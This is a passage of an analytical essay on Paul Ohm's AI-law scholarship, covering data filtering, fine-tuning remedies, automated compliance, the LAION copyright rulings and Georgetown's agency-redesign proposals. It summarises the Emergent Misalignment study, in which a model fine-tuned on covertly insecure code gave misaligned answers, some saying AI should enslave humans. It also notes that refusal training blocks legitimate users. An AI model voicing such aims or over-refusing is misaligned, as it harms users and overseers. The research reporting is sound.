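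Ohm had expected filtering pretraining data to be costly, inaccurate and harmful to the model's general abilities. Filtering out detailed knowledge of pathogens had none of these problems, but a model can do most things without that knowledge. Rudeness and prejudice appear throughout ordinary writing and are much harder to remove. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a model with access to a search engine would need other safeguards.

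The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. It is unclear whether Moonshot removed the material from pretraining, fine-tuning or both, so the result doesn't help much in choosing between them. The modest drop may mean that a model can work out much about hacking from its knowledge of programming.

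Ohm's warning about side effects turned out to be too mild. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

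A judge who orders a narrow change therefore can't assume its effects will be narrow, and the company may have to retest the whole model, which adds to the cost of the fix. But Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reversed the damage with a few hundred harmless examples. This supports Ohm's point that engineers can observe a mistake in fine-tuning and correct it cheaply.

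### Regulating uses instead

A rival view is that the law should regulate what people do with AI and leave training methods to engineers. Ohm himself noted that technology statutes usually address a system's effects, not its design. Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers behind the Netflix study, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor gave a technical argument for this view in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so engineers who fine-tune it to refuse stop both. A law against fraud applies only to the fraudster, and Congress doesn't have to rewrite it when engineers change how they build models.

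But punishment comes too late if someone has already used a downloaded model to make a biological weapon. And when a chatbot defames someone while answering an innocent question, there is no malicious user to punish. For defamation, a legislature could require a result, such as a low rate of false accusations, and let the company choose how to achieve it. Ohm's comparison would still be useful in court, for example when a company says it can't fix a model without spending $100 million to train a new one.

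### The prediction of "compliance zero"

Under either kind of law, companies will have to work out what it requires and document what they did. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) predicted that AI would soon do this work so cheaply that "we should consider most regulations to impose no compliance burden whatsoever".

Ohm defined compliance burden as the paperwork, analysis and judgment needed to follow a rule, not the changes in conduct that the rule requires. If a city bans facial recognition, the burden includes the forms showing that the police have stopped using it, but not the cost of finding another way to identify suspects. Ohm argued that most compliance work is simple legal work, so AI should be able to take over a larger share of it than of legal work in general.

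He illustrated this with the EU's AI Act, a novel-length law that is hard to read. A language model can summarize it in seconds. The Act puts its heaviest duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The makers must record the system's purpose, design and development, assess the training data for bias, and write instructions for customers. Ohm thought language models could do most of this. Companies must also teach their staff about AI, and a model could generate training videos for them. He expected AI to help only partly with the cybersecurity requirements.

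Ohm called this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. It matches each duty with something AI can do, but it doesn't measure how long the work takes or how many errors remain. Writing is also only part of the difficulty, since a model can't accurately describe how a company collected its data if nobody kept a record.

The high-risk duties haven't yet provided a real test because an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

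### What the Hamburg courts decided

Ohm's one example from legal practice was the photographer Robert Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION, a German nonprofit. LAION had published a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, with links to the images, and many companies used it to train image generators. To build the dataset, LAION downloaded images, including one of Kneschke's, and used a trained model to check whether their descriptions were accurate.

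German law has two exceptions that allow such copying for text and data mining, a general one and one for scientific research. Owners can opt out only of the general one, and for works online the opt-out must be machine-readable. Much of the expert discussion had focused on robots.txt, a standard file listing the pages automated programs may visit. The objection on the website with Kneschke's photograph was in ordinary prose. Ohm wrote that the trial court accepted such prose as machine-readable because language models can find and understand it.

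That overstates the ruling. In September 2024 the court dismissed the claim under the research exception, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, so the opt-out could not affect the result. Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?* explains that the court's comments on the opt-out were an aside. The judges were only inclined to accept an opt-out written in prose, depending on what technology could do when LAION collected the image.

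In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg disagreed with the aside and held that LAION could rely on both exceptions, Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports. The website's terms prohibited bots and scraping but did not mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to infer that they ruled it out. The court found that the technology to do this did not exist in 2021, when the events took place.

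This removes Ohm's best legal support, but it leaves room for his broader idea, because the court judged machine-readability by the technology of the time. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) doubts that a court would reach the same result if the same facts had arisen in 2025. It also points out that software can't act reliably on an opt-out unless everyone agrees on what its terms mean. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, had drafted only two definitions for this purpose and was not close to agreeing on either.

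Kneschke's case then went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which scheduled a hearing for September 3, 2026, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). On September 9, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the court was poised to refer the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. The Federal Court's decision is due on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

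Even if the trial court's reading prevails, the case is an odd example of falling costs. Companies that collect images would have a new duty to run a language model over terms of use that they could previously ignore, though each check would be cheap.

### How much of the cost will remain

Ohm acknowledged that AI will not remove every compliance cost. Companies must still pay to set up and run the software. Rules that require people to deal with one another, such as through a board review or a public consultation, can't be fully automated, and people will still have to interpret vague rules. He also warned legislators against writing laws too complicated for people to understand just because compliance is cheap.

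In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) independently reached many of the same conclusions as Ohm, although they place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI. They expect larger costs to remain than Ohm does, because AI can't guard a data center or shorten a six-month waiting period, and some safety tests need human testers. They also think he largely neglected timing. Even if AI will make a rule cheap to follow in three years, a company that must follow it now has to pay the current, higher cost.

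Their solution is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until AI can handle most of the compliance work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* gives the example of a law restricting the export of models that could help an amateur engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test can identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with error rates of at most 1%. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a dangerous model might arrive before the test does. The EU's postponement also gives compliance software time to improve, but the new dates don't depend on whether it does.

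O'Keefe and Frazier define compliance costs more broadly than Ohm and include the cost of changing a product. They cite estimates that quality rules add 23% to the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% to the cost of steel. AI might reduce the part of those increases that comes from inspection records, but firms would still have to pay for stronger components. They also cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labor costs on regulatory tasks. Eliminating that expense would be worthwhile, but 1.34% hardly fits Ohm's description of compliance costs as "crippling", at least for the average firm.

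In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026), Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that cheaper legal work may not mean cheaper results. When both sides in a lawsuit get better tools, each can produce more work for the other to answer. Computers made it easier to search for evidence, but litigants also used the growing number of digital files to raise their opponents' costs. Contracts can expand in the same way. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016.

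Their argument is about lawsuits and contracts, and it only partly applies to compliance. A company that files a safety report usually has no opponent trying to outdo it. But a regulator who knows that reports are cheap to produce may ask for more of them, and officials still need time to read them. Ohm also claims that most compliance is legal work, which is a problem for the cheap AI consultancies he expects to serve small businesses, because US states allow only licensed lawyers to practice law. Curl and colleagues say it is unclear how those rules apply to AI tools. LegalZoom, which automates legal documents, has been sued repeatedly over the rules.

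The price of AI is falling fast enough to support Ohm's thesis. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work, though two reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Much compliance work is more routine than Epoch's research, but the models also struggled to pick out key findings, a skill that matters in risk assessments.

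As AI gets cheaper, checking its work becomes a larger share of the remaining cost. If an employee needs 40 hours to write an assessment but 10 hours to check a model's draft, a quarter of the labor remains even if the model is free. To bring that labor close to zero, companies must be able to trust most drafts without a full review.

Ohm replied to skeptics that if AI makes too many mistakes to do simple compliance work, governments have all the more reason to regulate it. That is a fair point about AI companies, but it doesn't support the economic argument. If the software is unreliable, a bank or a hospital still has to pay people to comply, and legislators still have to count that cost.

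In June 2026, Ohm reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship. He favored their view of AI as "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, and put the burden of proof on people who predict something unprecedented. He did not discuss compliance costs, but Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits poorly with his essay's forecast that these costs will "soon" approach zero. They argue that society adopts inventions slowly, even when the technology improves fast. Compliance costs will not approach zero until companies have reorganized their work around AI and regulators trust the results, which could take much longer than Ohm predicted.

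Ohm mainly criticized Narayanan and Kapoor for paying too little attention to how AI strengthens companies that are already too powerful. His fine-tuning essay is open to a similar criticism. In it, he recommended a fairly hands-off approach to pretraining, although he admitted that this could entrench the few companies that can afford to pretrain models.

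## Ohm's ideas in the Institute's teaching and policy work

Ohm has dealt more directly with the power of large technology companies in policy papers he wrote with colleagues at the Institute. The law school's dean said in The Hoya's *Law Center Launches New Institute* that Georgetown created the Institute to consolidate its existing technology policy programs. Georgetown Law's *Faculty Directors* lists Ohm, Julie Cohen and Tanina Rostain as the Institute's directors. Ohm's Georgetown Law biography also lists him as a faculty director of the separate Center on Privacy and Technology, but the Center's page on the Georgetown Law site lists him as a faculty advisor.

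Much of the Institute's work on AI is teaching and meetings. In August 2024 it gave congressional and federal agency staff three days of classes on AI, according to Georgetown Law's *Artificial Intelligence*. That year it also helped organize closed roundtables on how the government hires AI specialists and buys and uses AI systems. In November 2025 it launched an initiative on how AI is changing legal practice, according to Georgetown Law's *Georgetown AI and the Legal Profession (GAILP)*. Ohm's title is not evidence that he designed any of these programs.

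Ohm first taught a course on AI law at Georgetown in fall 2023. Its readings became the starting point for a textbook, *Artificial Intelligence Law, a Casebook*, with Kaminski and Selbst, who teach at other schools. The three posted the original reading list in January 2024 for other teachers to use. In May 2026 they announced a publisher and said they expected the book to be ready for fall courses.

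### Teaching law students to program

Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle created Computer Programming for Lawyers and taught it together in spring 2016. Students need no programming experience. They learn the programming language Python and complete a graded problem set every week. According to an article excerpted by Digital.NYC, they write short programs that find related terms and ideas in Supreme Court opinions better than Google or ordinary legal software does. An intermediate course followed in 2018, and in one assignment students' programs competed at rock, paper, scissors.

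The first class had about 20 places and a waiting list of 130. A year later the law school had five programming classes and still couldn't meet demand. According to his biography, Ohm has since taught Python to hundreds of students with no programming experience.

Ohm thinks programming makes lawyers better and more efficient. On the course's blog, he responded to the suggestion that lawyers hire programmers instead by noting that programmers often earn more than new lawyers. That argument is weaker now that AI models can write short programs very cheaply. Mark Patterson, who taught the course at Fordham, gave a more durable reason in *A Different Kind of Legal Code* (Fordham Law News, 2019). He said that programmers know what they can and can't do easily, and that law students without programming experience can't judge this. A lawyer negotiating an order to change a company's software needs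 that judgment no matter who writes the code.

The law school offers the course for credit and Ohm heads it, so it is not an Institute program. Fordham is the clearest example of another school adopting the course. According to the Harris County Law Library, the University of New South Wales planned a course on the Georgetown model, but that doesn't establish that the university used Ohm's materials. According to Ohm's biography, he has shared his materials with "numerous colleagues" who now teach similar courses, but it doesn't name their schools.

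The Institute has also influenced Ohm's scholarship. In the acknowledgments of his essay on fine-tuning, he thanks the Technology Law Scholars program, the Institute's program for J.D. students, for feedback but doesn't specify what he changed in response.

### Redesigning the Governance Stack

The Institute's most ambitious policy project is Redesigning the Governance Stack, an attempt to rebuild the federal agencies that oversee technology companies. Its main authors are Cohen, Ohm, Nina-Simone Edwards and Meg Leta Jones, a faculty advisor to the Institute. Georgetown Law's *Redesigning the Governance Stack Project* lists six papers:

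- *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy* (Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2023), on how agencies can find out what happens inside digital systems
- *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use*, on how agencies buy and build software
- *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), on how agencies make rules
- *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance*, on how people affected by rules can help shape them
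- *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), on how to control the agencies themselves
- *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), on how agencies punish and correct violations

The 2025 paper on rulemaking begins by observing that a company can change an app for all its users in a day, while an ordinary federal rule takes about four years on average. That average comes from only 16 rules in a 2009 government report, which took from about one year to nearly 14. Cohen and colleagues attribute much of the delay to companies that flood agencies with comments or use comments to prepare for a lawsuit. They want Congress to give regulators several new powers.

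*Data-flow restrictions* would limit what data a company collects, where it keeps the data and how quickly information spreads. A regulator might require phones to store location data on the device and let only registered apps use it. Google voluntarily took a similar step when it changed Location History. A regulator could also cap how many times users may repost a message and adjust the cap after seeing the results. Because the cap would apply regardless of a message's content, Cohen and colleagues think it may survive a First Amendment challenge more easily than a ban on false claims.

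*Continuous adversarial testing* means repeatedly trying to make a system fail or cause harm. A company would have to notify regulators before launching a system, changing it significantly or putting it to a new use. Government experts and approved outside researchers would then run standard tests and look for problems nobody had predicted. They would test a system again before a new use, even if it had already passed, because a chatbot that works safely as a tutor might give dangerous advice about medication. Companies adjust some systems every day, so the effect of the notification requirement would depend heavily on which changes count as significant.

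In a *policy sandbox*, an agency would try out stricter oversight, whereas in an ordinary regulatory sandbox it relaxes its rules so that a company can try out a product. The agency would publish a plan for comment, record what it was testing and why, and revise the requirements as evidence came in. Congress would have to authorize this first, and agencies could not delegate the power to contractors. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that policy sandboxes would require overriding existing case law. In 2020, a federal appeals court struck down a planned Securities and Exchange Commission experiment with different trading fees.

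*Premarket licensing* would require companies to get approval before releasing certain systems. It is modeled on the federal approval processes for drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants. Large language models might need one kind of license and social media recommendation systems another. Cohen and colleagues would reserve licensing for serious threats to health, safety or critical systems, and concede it can be very slow.

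The paper also proposes replacing parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make rules. Congress would abolish formal rulemaking, which involves a hearing with cross-examination, and the special procedures that slow the FTC's rules on unfair and deceptive practices. Agencies would keep the more common process of proposing a rule and taking comments, but they could put off answering a regulated industry's objections until a later round. They would also have to update their rules periodically, though a rule would stay in force if the agency missed an update.

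Licensing language models is in some tension with Ohm's fine-tuning essay, which recommended a fairly hands-off approach to pretraining. The two are compatible if a regulator examines only the finished model and accepts fine-tuning as a remedy. His prediction in "Toward Compliance Zero" is less helpful for licensing because, although AI may draft an application cheaply, a company would still have to wait for the regulator's decision.

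### Seams and friction

Two ideas in the 2025 paper have clear precedents in Ohm's scholarship. Brett Frischmann and Ohm developed one in "Governance Seams" (2023). A governance seam is a boundary deliberately built into a technical system where people or institutions can exercise oversight. For example, if a company joined its payment service to its dominant messaging app so closely that outsiders couldn't see what passed between them, a regulator could order it to maintain a working interface between the two. A rival payment service could then connect to the app, and an inspector could check what data crosses the interface.

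Cohen and colleagues cite "Governance Seams" when they recommend that regulators have the power to require such boundaries. The citation documents Ohm's influence, though the same passage also cites a 2012 book by Cohen and an article by Janet Vertesi on the value of seams in technical systems.

Ohm and Frankle, his partner in the programming course, wrote about friction in "Desirable Inefficiency" (2018). Friction is delay or effort deliberately built into a system to protect a public value. Their examples include a stock exchange that sends every electronic order through a 38-mile coil of fiber-optic cable. This delays orders by a fraction of a millisecond, which is enough to remove the fastest traders' advantage.

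The 2025 paper also uses delayed trading as an example, and would let regulators replace a social media app's infinite scroll with page breaks. Its bibliography lists "Desirable Inefficiency" and a 2023 article on friction and false news that Ohm wrote with Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Ashwin Ramaswami. Its passage on friction, however, cites an article by Frischmann and Susan Benesch. Ohm's earlier work is clearly part of the paper's background, but the citations don't show which author proposed the idea.

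A link to "Broken Promises" is more speculative. Cohen and colleagues argue that restrictions on how companies use data after collecting it often "come too late". Ohm's 2010 article makes a similar objection to punishing only the misuse of leaked data, but the 2025 paper doesn't cite it.

### Controlling faster agencies

The May 2026 paper discusses the danger that agencies with these powers might abuse them or make serious mistakes. Cohen and colleagues propose that Congress direct an agency to watch for a particular threat, such as social media's effects on mental health or data centers' use of water. When the agency's indicators supported a reasonable forecast of harm, it could demand information from the companies involved, order design changes or require review of new products. Courts would defer to the agency's reasonable reading of the evidence if its response was proportionate. Companies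 could challenge the choice of indicators or the demand for information only when appealing a later action.

The paper also recommends that agencies put a "precautionary thumb on the scale" when they consider rare catastrophes. A month later, in his review of Narayanan and Kapoor, Ohm put the burden of proof on people who predict that AI will do something unprecedented. These positions are compatible, because a regulator can take precautions against an unlikely event without predicting it. But when the evidence of danger is thin, the first position supports precautions more than the second does.

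For AI that agencies use themselves, Cohen and colleagues propose looking for patterns of error instead of relying mainly on individual appeals. An agency that used AI to decide disability claims, for example, would publish approval rates for different groups, and human experts would review a sample of cases without seeing the system's recommendations. If the reviewers found that the system gave too little weight to a certain kind of medical evidence, the agency would automatically reprocess every affected claim, including those of applicants who had never appealed.

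Most appeals would be pooled for the same reason. Pooling would work less well for someone whose claim failed because of an unusual mistake, such as a misread doctor's letter, since a single case doesn't show a pattern. Applicants could talk to a trained employee, who could only explain the process and flag the case for another team. Cohen and colleagues believe the Constitution requires some role for appeals, but they don't say how quickly a person with a one-off error would get an answer.

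They would also create an Office of Government Integrity to look for misuse of government systems and data. It could inspect other agencies' systems but not alter them, and its staff could not view citizens' personal data. The office could not stop abuses, but it would have to report them to the White House, Congress and, in the worst cases, the public.

The July 2026 paper concerns enforcement against companies. Cohen and colleagues want companies to document how their policies become code, so that investigators can compare what a company promised with what its software does. They also recommend limiting some prosecutorial discretion and having federal and state enforcers compete in a coordinated way, so that if one agency declined to act, another might. Agencies could order changes to a product's design and bring charges against responsible individuals as well as the corporation.

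### The case for soft law

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, prefers "soft law" for AI, meaning flexible tools such as voluntary standards, best practices and agency guidance, backed by existing laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products. He shares the Georgetown authors' belief that ordinary rulemaking moves too slowly for digital technology, but he concludes that government should rely less on rulemaking. Under soft law, an industry can revise a standard without waiting for Congress, and a new company can sell its product without first paying for a license application. Licensing could strengthen the large companies that Ohm worries about, because they can best withstand the delay.

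Soft law works best when companies have their own reasons to cooperate, as they do when customers demand secure software. It is weaker when a harmful practice is profitable. A company that makes money from subscriptions people can't easily cancel has little reason to follow a voluntary guideline against them. Soft law also has accountability problems. Cohen and colleagues point out that powerful companies are especially well placed to influence informal guidance and the working groups that write best practices.

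The Georgetown proposals face a more immediate obstacle because most of them need Congress to act. Ohm expects little of any comprehensive privacy law that Congress might pass. If Congress can't pass a strong privacy law, it is unlikely to replace much of the Administrative Procedure Act and create a licensing system for AI.

The courts have also been giving agencies less leeway. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused an air-quality rule because the agency had probably failed to answer an important objection raised in comments, whereas the 2025 paper would let agencies postpone such answers. The next day, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. That decision doesn't prevent Congress from telling courts to defer on questions of evidence, but it suggests that the justices would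 examine a broad grant of power closely. Cohen and colleagues answer that the law should change where it conflicts with their proposals. This is reasonable for a long-term blueprint, but it gives agencies little they can use now.

The main question is whether agencies can act quickly and still answer to the public and the courts. The Georgetown plan is most convincing for measures that an agency can easily reverse. If a cap on reposts blocks emergency warnings, the agency can raise it within days, so postponing a full court challenge does limited damage. A licensing decision is harder to undo because a small company denied a license may fail before its appeal is heard. An administration could also use the same power to punish a company for its politics.

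The proposed safeguards are also weakest against a determined president. Cohen and colleagues write that the second Trump administration dismissed most of the inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside agencies. The integrity office they propose could expose abuse, but it would depend on Congress or the courts to act on its reports.

The authors and invited experts were due to discuss the project's findings and future at a public symposium on September 18 and 19, 2026. Georgetown Law's event announcement, *The Redesigning the Governance Stack Project* (2026), already described the project in the past tense. In October, Georgetown Law's main project page mentioned no results from the symposium and no law or agency that had adopted a proposal. These omissions are weak evidence about adoption, because agencies can borrow an idea without telling its authors. Similar rules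 wouldn't prove influence either, because drug licensing and regulatory sandboxes existed before the papers, which drew on them. Crediting the project with a new law would require a citation, testimony or a drafter's account connecting the two.
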